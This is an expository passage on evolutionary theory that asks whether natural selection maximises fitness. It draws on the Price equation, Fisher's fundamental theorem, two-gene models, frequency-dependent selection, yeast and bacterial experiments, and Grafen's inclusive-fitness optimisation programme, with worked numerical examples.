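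Wright's equation has a related problem when a gene has more than two alleles. Edwards (2000), in *Sewall Wrightʹs Equation Δq=(q(1−q) ∂w/∂q)/2w*, showed that the slope in the equation is then no longer a gradient of the mean fitness surface in the conventional sense. *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, a book chapter, notes that even where selection raises mean fitness, it usually does not take the steepest route. The chapter treats this as a reason not to liken selection to choosing actions for a goal.

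Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes selection and optimisation methods with one formula. In the simplest case, the change in a set of traits or parameters is **Mf**. The force **f** describes how steeply performance changes with each parameter, and the metric **M** is a table of numbers that rescales the force in each direction. In plain gradient ascent, **M** is the step size, which is the same in every direction. In Newton's method, **M** depends on curvature, so steps are longer where the surface is nearly straight and shorter where it bends sharply. In natural selection, **M** describes how much each trait varies in the population and which traits vary together.

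Selection has no effect on leg length if every animal's legs are the same length, even if longer legs would greatly increase fitness. Strong selection also uses up the variation it depends on, so progress in a direction slows until mutation or some other process restores that variation. Frank contrasts this with CMA-ES, a popular optimisation program that imitates evolution but is designed to keep enough variety among its candidates to go on searching. Engineers can also choose the metric, which in a population is just whatever variation exists.

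We can conclude less from the gradient form than it first seems, because it depends partly on the choice of metric. If a smooth process always raises some quantity until it comes to rest, mathematicians can find a measure of distance that makes the process gradient ascent on that quantity, at least away from its resting points. But the Fisher metric depends only on the types' shares of the population, so the same metric works for any set of constant fitnesses. In these simple models, mean fitness therefore doesn't just happen to rise, since changing the fitnesses also changes where the population goes. If malaria disappeared and AA people became the fittest, the sickle-cell population would move toward the new peak, much as gradient ascent moves toward 7 when a user replaces the 3 in its formula with 7.

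### The Price equation

Fitness need not be the same in parents and offspring, and neither need any other trait. In 1970 the American scientist George Price published an equation that separates the effect of selection on a trait from the effect of imperfect inheritance. Let *z* be any measurable trait, such as height, and let *w* be fitness. The change in the population's average *z* over a generation is

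Δ*z̄* = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)] / *w̄*

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring, and negative if they tend to have fewer. In the second term, Δ*z* is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. E is the average over all parents, and multiplying by *w* gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

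Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, describes the equation as essentially a mathematical identity. It holds for anything that one can trace from one time to the next, and ecologists and epidemiologists also use it. The second term can reflect mutation, a changed environment, or the tendency of exceptional parents to have less exceptional children. Because the equation follows from the definition of an average, it cannot predict whether a trait will increase unless we know who reproduces and what their offspring are like.

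The trait can also be fitness itself. If clones breed true and each type's fitness is constant, the second term is zero. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so mean fitness rises by

Δ*w̄* = Var(*w*) / *w̄*

The clones A and B from the first section, with fitnesses of 1.2 and 1.5, can be used to check this. At the start, half the population is 0.15 below the mean of 1.35 and half is 0.15 above it, so the variance is 0.15², or 0.0225. Dividing by 1.35 gives 0.0167, which is exactly the rise in mean fitness in the first generation, from 1.35 to 1.3667. By generation 20, nearly all the population is B, the variance is only about 0.001, and mean fitness rises by less than 0.001 per generation. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) points out that dividing by mean fitness applies to models with separate generations. In continuous time, with fitness as a growth rate, the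 rate of increase equals the variance, as in Baez's paper.

Mutation brings in the second term. Suppose a tenth of B's offspring are born as type A. One hundred B parents still have 150 offspring, but 15 of these are A. With the 120 offspring of A parents, that makes 135 of each type, so mean fitness is still 1.35. Selection raises mean fitness by 0.0167, and mutation lowers it by the same amount. The population will stay half A and half B, even though selection still favours B and an all-B population would have a mean fitness of 1.5.

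*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) similarly separates selection from mutation for clones with constant fitness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) concludes that mean fitness is guaranteed to increase only if mutation rates are very low. Without mutation, mean fitness rises until only the fittest of the original types remain.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

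In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher stated that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. He called this the fundamental theorem of natural selection and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics, the law that entropy never decreases in an isolated system. Because a variance cannot be negative, the theorem seemed to imply that selection never lowers mean fitness, and Wright and many others read it as support for the adaptive landscape. But as a claim about mean fitness, the theorem is true only under special conditions, and for about forty years most geneticists thought that Fisher had either made a mistake or left out his assumptions.

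Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that Fisher had meant something else. Fisher's meaning depends on an allele's average effect, which is how much fitness changes on average, in the current population, with each extra copy of the allele. Adding up the average effects of all a person's alleles gives a prediction of their fitness. The variance of these predictions is the additive genetic variance, the quantity in Fisher's theorem. It leaves out any variation in fitness that depends on how alleles combine.

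Mean fitness can change because alleles become more or less common, or because their average effects change. If *Q* is the frequency of an allele and *b* is its average effect, with a prime marking the next generation, and if the sums run over all the alleles, Price's reasoning gives

Δ*w̄* = Σ *b*Δ*Q* + Σ *Q*′Δ*b*

Fisher's theorem is about the first sum, the change that would occur if allele frequencies changed but average effects did not. Fisher attributed this part to natural selection. He attributed the second sum to changes in the environment, in which he included the weather, competition with other species and even interactions between genes. In his view, a change in the frequency of one gene changes the environment of the others.

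In the first generation of the sickle-cell example, S has a frequency of 50 percent, and replacing a copy of A with S lowers fitness by 0.35 on average. The additive genetic variance is 0.0613, a little over half of the total variance in fitness. Dividing it by the mean fitness of 0.775 gives a predicted rise in mean fitness of 0.0790, but the actual rise is 0.0676. The rest of the change is a fall of 0.0115, because S does less harm as it becomes rarer. Once its frequency has dropped to 38.7 percent, a larger share of its copies are in healthy carriers, and an extra copy lowers fitness by only 0.25.

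In any large population that meets a few mild conditions, the theorem gives the first part of the change in mean fitness exactly, but not the total change. Price thought that mean fitness was about as likely to fall under natural selection as to rise, because the standard for measuring fitness keeps changing. The theorem guarantees only that selection makes a population fitter for the conditions of a moment earlier.

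Fisher seems to have understood this limit. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, reports that Fisher emphatically denied in 1941 that he had ever written about the evolution of mean fitness. Price explains why Fisher found the total change in mean fitness uninteresting. A species' long-run average growth rate has to be close to zero, whatever selection does, because a species whose rate stayed well above zero would overrun the earth and one whose rate stayed well below zero would die out. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, called Wright's and Fisher's theories incommensurable because Wright was offering a detailed model of how populations change.

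Biologists still disagree about whether the theorem matters. Price judged it correct but less important than Fisher thought. Ewens (1989), in *An interpretation and proof of the fundamental theorem of natural selection*, found problems with it as a claim about total mean fitness when several genes are involved. Ewens and Lessard (2015), in *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, were unhappy even with calling the first sum the change due to selection or the change due to gene frequencies, and they doubted the theorem's long-term relevance. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* is more favourable and uses the theorem as a first step in separating the forces that act on mean fitness, including crowding and a deteriorating environment.

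Frank defends Fisher's method by comparing it to the way physicists isolate gravity from friction. He also compares it to training a neural network, where a program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the objective if the others stayed the same. The comparison is close for one gene with constant fitnesses and random mating, because the gap between Fisher's prediction and the total change becomes negligible if the steps are small enough, as it does in gradient ascent. But if fitnesses depend on how common the types are, or if several genes interact, average effects can change as quickly as allele frequencies do, and smaller steps do not make the gap negligible. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran published a model with two genes in which selection lowers mean fitness.

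## When natural selection lowers fitness or has no quantity to raise

Mean fitness rises reliably in the one-gene model because the model leaves out most of what could stop it. With two genes, mean fitness can fall even though the fitness of every genotype stays constant. If an organism's fitness depends on its competitors, selection can favour the fitter type in every generation and still leave the population worse off. In some cases the types cannot be ranked from worse to better, so selection has no quantity to raise.

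### Several genes

*The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) lists three results that Moran proved about the standard two-gene model. Allele frequencies alone do not determine mean fitness. A population can stop changing where mean fitness is neither at a peak nor at any other flat point. Mean fitness can also fall from one generation to the next.

Natural selection can lower fitness when recombination occurs together with epistasis. Recombination shuffles a parent's genes into new combinations in its eggs or sperm, and epistasis means that the effect of one gene depends on another. As Birch explains, an allele that helps a parent can harm a child who inherits it alongside different genes.

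Suppose one gene has alleles A and a, and a second gene, on another chromosome, has alleles B and b. An animal has a fitness of 1 if it carries both alleles of each gene, 0.8 if it has two identical copies of each gene, and 0.6 if it carries both alleles of one gene but only one allele of the other. At the start, half of all eggs and sperm carry A with B, and the other half carry a with b. Half of the newborns then have a fitness of 1 and half have 0.8, so the mean is 0.9. But the fittest animals produce eggs or sperm with all four combinations, AB, Ab, aB and ab, in equal numbers, so many of the next generation carry both alleles of only one gene and have a fitness of 0.6.

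| Generation | Frequency of A and of B | Newborns with a fitness of 0.6 | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0.900 |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 0.780 |
| 2 | 50% | 47% | 0.758 |
| Eventually | 50% | 50% | 0.750 |

Mean fitness falls by a sixth although no allele becomes more or less common. In the first generation, the selection term of the Price equation adds 0.011 to mean fitness, and the inheritance term subtracts 0.131. A claim that selection maximises fitness in sexual organisms has to allow for recombination, even if one attributes the fall to recombination rather than selection, because recombination is how these organisms inherit their genes.

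The resting point is not a peak either. Mean fitness would be higher if either pair, AB and ab or Ab and aB, were slightly more common than chance would make it, but recombination removes any such excess. The third and fourth conditions on the checklist therefore fail, because the steps do not raise the function and the stopping point is not a maximum. Birch reports that Ewens and the mathematician Samuel Karlin later found more models like Moran's. These models show that theory cannot guarantee a rise in mean fitness, but they do not show how often it falls in nature.

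### Fitness that depends on competitors

Under frequency-dependent selection, a type's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, shows how such selection can lower mean fitness. Two individuals meet, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

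Suppose these payoffs are numbers of offspring, individuals meet at random, and offspring behave as their parents did. If a fraction *p* of the population cooperates, a cooperator has a fitness of 3*p*, and a defector has a fitness of 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. A defector's fitness is therefore always higher, by 1 + *p*. Mean fitness is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which falls as cooperators become rarer.

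| Generation | Cooperators | Fitness of a cooperator | Fitness of a defector | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 92.6% | 2.78 | 4.71 | 2.92 |
| 8 | 58.0% | 1.74 | 3.32 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 25.4% | 0.76 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| 12 | 2.9% | 0.09 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Eventually | 0% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In every generation the fitter type spreads and mean fitness falls, from almost 3 to 1 overall. Goetz counted a process as maximising whatever it generally increases, and by that rule selection minimises mean fitness here. The third condition on the checklist fails, and so does the first, because a defector's fitness is not fixed but falls from close to 5 when defectors are rare to 1 when only defectors are left.

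Forests are a familiar case. In a population of low bushes, a plant that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take more of the light and water. Trunks therefore spread, but once every plant has one, the trees shade each other. They all grow wood with energy that the bushes used for fruit, so they may leave fewer offspring than the bushes did.

Biologists have watched something similar in *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When food runs out, its cells gather into mounds and some turn into hardy spores. Strains called cheaters benefit by exploiting the cooperation of others. Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer reported in 2003 that cheaters could become so common that whole laboratory populations died out. For *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium* (2005), they starved nine natural strains from distant places in every possible pairing. In most mixtures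 each strain harmed the other, and total spore production fell, sometimes to extinction.

The 2005 experiment combined strains from different places, so it shows that competition can make a group's output collapse, but not how often selection causes this in the wild. Laboratory conditions may also exaggerate the problem. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* suggests that cheating is rarer among bacteria that have recently fed on poor prey than among the well-fed cells used in most experiments.

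Frequency dependence can also lead a population to a stable equilibrium where fitness is at a minimum, as in a 1967 model that Birch cites. Such points are important in adaptive dynamics, which studies whether rare mutants can spread in an environment shaped by the existing population. For example, a bird population might evolve towards the best beak size for the most common seeds. Once nearly every bird has that beak, they all compete for the same seeds, and birds with slightly larger or smaller beaks may do better. If so, selection has led the population to a beak size that is worse than the sizes on either side of it. In adaptive dynamics models, the population often splits in two at such a point, and each half evolves in its own direction.

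### Types that cannot be ranked

In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector does better than a cooperator in every population, but in some competitions no type always does best. Certain bacteria make a toxin to which they are immune, and they beat sensitive bacteria by killing them. Bacteria that keep the immunity but stop making the toxin save energy, so they beat the toxin-makers. Immunity also slows growth, so sensitive bacteria beat immune bacteria that don't make the toxin. As in rock, paper, scissors, each type beats one rival and loses to the other.

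If a single score decided these contests, the immune type would have to score higher than the toxin-maker, the sensitive type higher than the immune type, and the toxin-maker higher than the sensitive type. No three numbers can be ordered this way. For the same reason, no function could rise all the way round the circle that the two adjustments to *xy* trace.

Selection doesn't raise mean fitness here either. Suppose that every type has a fitness of 2, plus 1 for each win and minus 1 for each loss, averaged over random encounters. Each encounter adds as much to one side as it takes from the other, so mean fitness stays at exactly 2 even as the types' shares change. The second condition on the checklist, that values are comparable over time, also fails in such a competition, because a second type can be better than the first it replaced, and a third better than the second, while the third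 is worse than the first.

Many ecologists have found cycles among types that live at the same time. It is harder to show that a lineage can evolve into something that loses to its own ancestor, because the ancestor is usually extinct. Paquin and Adams reported such a case in 1983. They grew yeast on limited glucose for some 250 to 300 generations and compared the clones that had taken over one after another. *Hunger Artists*, a later study of yeast, recounts that in some cultures each clone beat the one before it, but this advantage did not carry over to earlier clones.

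Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, doubt that the clones formed a line of descent. Paquin and Adams (1983) inferred four complete takeovers in 245 generations in one type of culture and six in 305 in another. But even the strongest beneficial mutations known in those conditions, with an advantage of about 30 percent, would each need at least 150 generations to take over a population of that size. Buskirk and colleagues think the 1983 experiment compared lineages that were living side by side.

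Their own experiment used frozen samples and genetic sequencing to avoid this problem. They had evolved about 600 yeast populations for 1,000 generations in a rich glucose medium, and noticed that a clone from the end of one population's run lost to its ancestor. They then competed clones from generations 0, 335 and 1,000 of that population against each other in pairs, starting each pair in several different proportions.

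| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| Generation 335 against generation 0 | The later clone is 3.8% fitter |
| Generation 1,000 against generation 335 | The later clone is 1.2% fitter |
| Generation 1,000 against generation 0 | Expected advantage of about 5%, but the later clone often loses |
| Generation 1,000 against generation 0 without its virus | The later clone is 4.3% fitter |

The explanation is a virus inside the yeast cells that produces a toxin that kills other yeast and makes its host immune. By generation 335 the virus had stopped producing the toxin, and by generation 1,000 it no longer made its host immune. Losing immunity did no harm while none of the surrounding yeast made the toxin. But when the researchers brought back the ancestor, its toxin killed the latest clone, unless that clone started out common enough that there was too little toxin to stop it.

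The mutations in the yeast's own genes were real improvements, as the competition against the virus-free ancestor shows. The virus changed because defective versions outcompeted the original inside the cells. Buskirk and colleagues showed this by putting the original virus and a mutant version into the same cells, then repeatedly restarting the population from a single cell so that cells had little chance to compete with each other. Every line still lost the ability to kill. The defective viruses had no measurable effect on their hosts' growth when no toxin was involved.

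By generation 1,000, about half of 142 populations had lost some or all of their killing ability, and about a tenth had also lost the immunity. The kinds of changes behind the reversal were therefore common, although the researchers traced the full sequence in only one population and knew of no other confirmed case along a single line of descent. In their commentary *Failure to progress*, Greig and Ono (2021) say the result confirms that natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness.

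### Genes that spread at their carriers' expense

Some genes, like the defective viruses, spread through an advantage inside the organism. An animal with two different alleles of a gene normally puts each into half of its eggs or sperm. In meiotic drive, one allele gets into more than half.

Suppose a driving allele gets into 90 percent of the eggs or sperm of animals that have one copy. One copy reduces an animal's fitness from 1 to 0.8, and two copies reduce it to 0.6. While the allele is rare, nearly all of its carriers have only one copy. They leave 80 percent as many offspring as other animals, but they pass the allele to 90 percent of them instead of 50 percent. The number of copies therefore grows each generation by a factor of 0.8 × 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.44, relative to the normal allele. The driving allele eventually replaces the normal one, and mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.6.

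In this example, no animal's fitness depends on the others and only one gene is involved, but the third condition fails because the inheritance is unfair. We also have to say whether we mean the fitness of the gene or of the animal, because the driving allele is the fittest available when we count copies of the gene, while the animals that carry it are the least fit in the population when we count offspring. Proofs that selection favours the best organisms therefore usually exclude drive. Birch notes that the biologist Alan Grafen's work on the subject assumes fair meiosis.

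### Bacteria whose fitness keeps rising

In the longest-running evolution experiment, by contrast, mean fitness has increased. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a common ancestor. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population to fresh glucose medium, and they periodically freeze a sample. They can measure how much fitness has changed by thawing the ancestor and growing it alongside later bacteria. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski reported in 2013 that mean fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations. The gains had slowed, but a curve with no upper limit fitted the data better than one that levels off.

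Fitness depends on competitors even in this experiment, which comes about as close as a living population can to the conditions in which selection should raise fitness. The medium and temperature stay the same, the bacteria reproduce asexually, and the researchers measure every population against the same competitor. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) studied five mutations that had been beneficial early in the experiment, using existing strains that differed from the ancestor by one or two of them. They competed pairs of strains, starting one at about 1, 20, 80 or 99 percent of the mixture. In about 80 percent of the pairs, the size of the advantage depended on the starting mixture, and it usually shrank as the mutant became more common.

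Part of the reason is that a fast-growing strain gains on a slow one only while there is sugar left. When the fast strain is in the majority, the sugar runs out sooner, so there is less time for the gap to widen. This effect can shrink an advantage but cannot reverse it, which helps explain how fitness can depend on the mixture and still keep rising. But in at least two pairs, the advantage switched to whichever strain was rare, so the two could coexist indefinitely.

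The steady rise in fitness is also measured against only one opponent, the ancestor. In several combinations of strains, Ascensao and colleagues could not correctly predict how two mutants would do against each other from how each did against a third strain, and the errors were typically around 20 percent. A score against the ancestor is a good measure of how much the bacteria have improved on it, but it cannot rule out that some later types beat each other in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

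### When a maximand exists

These examples leave open whether evolution might be maximising something other than mean fitness. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, worked out exactly when it does. They write ρ(*X*, *E*) for the long-run growth rate of a rare type *X* in an environment *E*, which includes competitors as well as food and weather. A rare type spreads if ρ is positive. For an established type in the environment it creates, ρ is zero, because a population that persists cannot grow or shrink forever.

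An optimisation principle, in their sense, is a function ψ of the type alone that evolution maximises whatever limits there are on the available types. One exists if and only if there is also a function φ of the environment alone such that

sign of ρ(*X*, *E*) = sign of [ψ(*X*) + φ(*E*)]

In words, we must be able to give each type a single score for its ability to cope and each environment a single score for its quality, so that a type grows whenever the two scores add up to more than zero. Types and environments can differ in many ways, but whether a type can grow in an environment must depend only on these two scores.

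One of their examples is a population of birds that compete for nest sites. Only birds with a site can breed, and those without one disappear. Suppose there are 100 sites and half of all birds survive the winter. If each nesting bird raises 3 young, 400 birds go into the winter and 200 come out to compete for the sites. A mutant that raises 5 young then multiplies by 0.5 × 6 × 100 ÷ 200, or 1.5, each year. It takes over, and 300 birds compete each spring. Evolution here maximises the number of young per nest, which has risen from 3 to 5. But each bird's chance of a site has fallen from a half to a third, so the population again only replaces itself, and mean fitness is 1, as it was before the mutant appeared.

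Metz and colleagues prove that whenever evolution maximises some score for types, it also minimises a score for the environment. They call this a pessimisation principle, because the winner is the type that can still survive in the worst conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, if each type cooperates with a fixed probability and crowding reduces everyone's offspring in the same proportion, a rare type spreads exactly when it cooperates less often than the established type. Evolution therefore maximises the tendency to defect and minimises how cooperative the surrounding population is.

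What evolution maximises can depend on how crowding works, even for the same organism. In another of their examples, an animal that spends *T* years as a juvenile has *T* − 1 offspring a year as an adult. If juveniles and adults both die at a rate of 0.25 a year in uncrowded conditions, their equations give three different answers for the best length of the juvenile period.

| Effect of crowding | What evolution maximises | Best juvenile period |
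|---|---|---|
| Raises the death rate equally at all ages | Growth rate in uncrowded conditions | 3.1 years |
| Lowers the birth rate | Expected lifetime offspring in uncrowded conditions | 5 years |
| Raises the death rate of juveniles only | Highest juvenile death rate at which the type can persist | 2.4 years |

Biologists often use the first two maximands as general definitions of fitness, but in this example each is correct for only one of the three kinds of crowding. In all three cases, the winner is the type that can withstand the most crowding of the kind that occurs.

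Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, describe three ways a maximand can fail to exist. Two types may each keep the other out once established, so that whichever arrives first wins. Two types may each be able to invade the other when rare, and so coexist. Three or more types may form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, possibly with some ties. If the types vary continuously and none of these happens, a maximand exists. A single pair of coexisting strains, such as either of the two *E. coli* pairs, is therefore enough to rule out a maximand.

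These results assume large populations and are simplest for organisms that reproduce asexually. For sexual organisms, they also require that the genetic system does not prevent the best type from taking over, as it does for sickle-cell anaemia when only the A and S alleles are present. Both groups of researchers regard maximands as exceptional. Metz and colleagues think maximands appear so often in published models because biologists, knowingly or not, choose models that have them. Their argument is mathematical and does not establish what fraction of real populations meets the condition.

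### Uphill on a moving landscape

Defenders of the claim that selection maximises fitness can reply to most of these examples that selection always pushes the population uphill, but the landscape moves at the same time. Birch explains Fisher's theorem with a similar image, in which selection pushes the population uphill with one hand and reshapes the landscape with the other, though he warns that the image can mislead.

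The prisoner's dilemma partly supports the reply. Between generations 8 and 9, the share of cooperators dropped from 58 to 42 percent. If each type had kept its earlier fitness, this change would have raised mean fitness from 2.40 to 2.66. But the fitness landscape also moved, because there were fewer cooperators to exploit, and the mean fell to 2.08.

This reply gives up the first condition on the checklist, that the function is fixed. If only outside causes such as the weather changed the landscape, selection would resemble an optimiser whose user keeps changing the objective. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the spread of defectors itself lowers the fitness of both types. "Uphill" then means only that types with above-average fitness are becoming more common, which is true by definition whenever selection acts on types that breed true. It is also true in a rock-paper-scissors cycle that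 makes no lasting progress. The reply also does not cover Moran's result or meiotic drive, where each genotype's fitness stays the same and inheritance lowers the average.

A more limited claim about maximisation holds even under frequency dependence. Gyllenberg and colleagues point out that if no rare mutant can invade an established type, that type has the highest growth rate of any available type in the environment it creates. Biologists can therefore often predict an organism's traits by measuring its environment and working out which traits would do best there, which is why optimisation models succeed as often as they do. The method works less well for predicting how fish will evolve under a new fishing policy, because the fish will change their environment as they evolve, and biologists would have to know the new environment in advance.

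## Organisms that behave as if maximising inclusive fitness

Behavioural ecologists, who study how animals' behaviour suits their surroundings, list the things an animal could feasibly do, estimate how many offspring each would bring it, and predict that the animal will do whatever brings the most. They rarely calculate a population's mean fitness. Their approach is as-if maximisation, because they predict that the animal will behave as a maximiser would, but they don't claim that it represents or wants the quantity being maximised. Similarly, a plant that adjusts its chemistry to the available light and water can behave as if it were maximising photosynthesis.

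Researchers seldom know which genes affect a behaviour, so they usually reason as if each option bred true, like the clonal types A and B. The biologist Alan Grafen named this shortcut the phenotypic gambit in 1984. *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* (Okasha and Paternotte, 2014) describes two assumptions behind it: that development does not greatly limit which phenotypes (sets of observable traits) can arise, and that the genetic system, unlike in sickle-cell anaemia, will not stop the best phenotype from taking over.

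### The optimisation programme

Grafen's Formal Darwinism project, a series of papers that began in 1999, tries to give this practice a mathematical basis. It connects the Price equation, which describes changes in gene frequency, to a way of writing down choices that Grafen borrowed from economics. In its simplest form, which comes from Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, the optimisation programme is

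choose *φ* from the set Φ to maximise *f*(*φ*)

Here *φ* is a phenotype, including any behavioural rules, Φ is the set of feasible phenotypes, and *f* gives each one a score. The programme has the same parts as the problem of finding the largest rectangle with a given perimeter. It contains no genes, generations or population, and writing it down does not imply that real organisms solve it.

Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, gives the example of an animal that can either eat or hide. Hiding has a payoff of 0.9, and eating has a payoff of 1.05 if the animal survives. A nearby predator kills an eating animal one time in five, so eating near a predator is worth 0.84 on average. The animal cannot see the predator, but it can hear whether the reeds rustle loudly or quietly. Grafen leaves the probabilities as symbols, but we can suppose that the predator is near half the time,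 and that the reeds are loud 90 percent of the time when it is near and 10 percent when it is far away.

| Rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always hide | 0.900 |
| Always eat | 0.945 |
| Eat when the reeds are quiet, hide when they are loud | 0.965 |
| Eat when the reeds are loud, hide when they are quiet | 0.881 |

Eating is the better choice only if the chance that the predator is near is below about 71 percent. That chance is 90 percent after a loud rustle and 10 percent after a quiet one. An animal that follows the third rule therefore behaves as though it knew the odds and revised them correctly after each sound. A deaf animal can use only the first two rules, and it does best by always eating. The optimal rule therefore depends on which rules the modeller includes in the feasible set.

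### The links to gene frequencies

The programme alone does not show that selection would produce the third rule. In *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, Grafen (2002) connects the programme to selection by defining the score as an individual's expected number of successful gametes (eggs or sperm that end up in offspring) relative to the population average. An extra offspring therefore counts twice as much in a year when the average animal leaves one as in a year when it leaves two.

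He then defines a population as having "no scope for selection" if the expected change in the frequency of every possible gene is zero. Possible genes include imaginary ones that happen to mark out any group of individuals. The population has "no potential for positive selection" if no feasible phenotype would spread after some individuals switched to it.

Three of Grafen's four links start from how well individuals solve the programme, and animals that can hear the reeds illustrate them.

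| The population | Example | Scope for selection | Potential for positive selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the best score | All follow the third rule | No | No |
| Everyone has the same score, but not the best | All always eat | No | Yes |
| Scores differ | Half always eat, half follow the third rule | Yes | Not specified |

When scores differ, the expected change in each gene's frequency equals the gene's covariance with the score. If the animals in the last row breed true, the third rule's share rises from 50 to about 50.5 percent in one generation.

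The fourth link runs in the opposite direction. If a population has neither scope nor potential for selection, every individual in it solves the programme. Without scope for selection, all the scores must be equal, because if some individuals had higher scores, an imaginary gene that marked them out would spread. The shared score must also be the highest available, because if a feasible phenotype had a higher one, it would spread, and the population would have potential for selection.

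Grafen admits that these results can look obvious, but he thinks they look that way to people who already take optimisation for granted. He wanted to derive optimisation from inheritance and reproduction alone. The results also imply that selection should shape an animal's heart, liver and brain as if they had a common goal, because the score is the same for every trait, whether one gene affects it or a hundred.

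### Why the score need not rise over time

Mathematicians who heard that selection maximises fitness usually looked for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never falls. Grafen calls this a stumbling block. He thinks the biologically interesting conclusion is about "how an individual's fitness would change if it changed its ...".

On Wright's landscape, allele frequencies vary. Grafen instead varies one individual's phenotype, holds the rest of the population fixed, and compares what the animal does with what it might have done. He measures fitness relative to the population mean, which always averages 1, so it makes no sense to ask whether the average rises. Grafen concludes that models in which mean fitness falls are irrelevant to his claim.

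He is right about what behavioural ecologists mean, but their claim is weaker than the one it replaces. Grafen's programme is mainly about points rather than a procedure for reaching them. Only the link for populations whose members have different scores covers the direction of change, and only for a single generation.

### Adding relatives

The 2006 paper extends the argument to social behaviour. The score is now inclusive fitness, which covers all of the individual's actions, whoever they affect, whereas Hamilton's rule applies to one action at a time.

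This version of the proof needs strong assumptions. The effects of different individuals' actions must add together, and each effect must depend only on the actor and not, for example, on the recipient's ability to use the help. A phenotype's fitness must not depend on how common it is. Finally, all individuals must face the same set of problems in life, apart from luck, so lightning may kill only some of them, but all must start with the same chance of being struck.

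Grafen shows how easily this last assumption fails with an example based on social wasps. A female can raise two daughters of her own, or help her sister raise four instead of two. Her relatedness to her sister is ¾, so by helping she would give up 2 and gain only ¾ × 2, or 1.5. But suppose daughters build nests together, and four of them succeed 60 percent of the time while two succeed only 10 percent. If we count successful nests, she gives up 0.1 and gains ¾ × 0.5, or 0.375, so helping is now the better choice. A third and fourth daughter add more to a female's success than a first and second, so females with families of different sizes face different problems.

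The quantity to be maximised can also differ between genes in the same body. A woman's relatedness to her full sister is ½ for genes on the non-sex chromosomes, ¾ for genes on the X chromosome and 1 for genes in the mitochondria. Children inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, so a man's children add nothing to the fitness of his mitochondrial genes. Grafen expects humans to behave roughly as if they were maximising inclusive fitness as calculated for the non-sex chromosomes, because these carry far more genes.

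### Best responses

When individuals affect each other, the best option for one often depends on what the others do. Game theorists call an option a best response if no other option does better given everyone else's behaviour. If everyone is playing a best response, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

Lehmann and Rousset (2019), in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, use this idea to say what evolution can maximise. They call a trait uninvadable if, once the whole population has it, every mutant with a different feasible trait dies out. An uninvadable trait must be a best response to itself.

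Selection lowers mean fitness in the prisoner's dilemma. But once everyone defects, every individual is doing the best it can, because a lone cooperator would get 0 instead of 1. Okasha and Paternotte use the same example to distinguish maximisation by individuals from maximisation of mean fitness.

When relatives interact, selection can raise mean inclusive fitness while lowering the average number of offspring. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, analyse a version of Hamilton's original model in which mean inclusive fitness never falls, which makes it a Lyapunov function. But it is not the number of offspring any individual has. Suppose a mutation raises its carrier's number of offspring by 10 percent of the usual number and lowers its neighbours' by 30 percent, and neighbours have a relatedness of 0.1. The mutation's inclusive fitness effect is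 0.1 − (0.1 × 0.3), or 0.07, so it spreads. By the time everyone carries it, mean inclusive fitness in Hamilton's sense has risen by 7 percent and the average number of offspring before crowding has fallen by 20 percent.

Lehmann and Rousset also consider animals that may sacrifice themselves for their neighbours. Let *z* be the probability that an animal does so and *zₙ* the probability among its neighbours. With a benefit of 5, its expected number of offspring is proportional to

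(1 − *z*)(1 + 5*zₙ*)

If neighbours have a relatedness of ½ and mutations have small effects, evolution settles at *z* = 0.2, where the average is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6. The average would be highest at *z* = 0.4, where it is 0.6 × 3, or 1.8. The animals still behave as if they were maximising log(1 − *z*) + ½ log(1 + 5*z*), but this quantity does not correspond to the survival or reproduction of the animal or its neighbours. The effects multiply instead of adding up, which Lehmann and Rousset consider the usual situation in social life. They therefore doubt that it is very useful to describe social animals as maximising agents in this strict sense.

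### Sickle-cell anaemia and the four links

Genetics can also keep a population from reaching the best phenotype. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, for example, most people lack the fittest genotype, AS. Grafen replies that this does not contradict his links. An allele that gave all its carriers the phenotype of AS people would spread, so there is potential for selection, and in that case the links do not imply that everyone is optimal.

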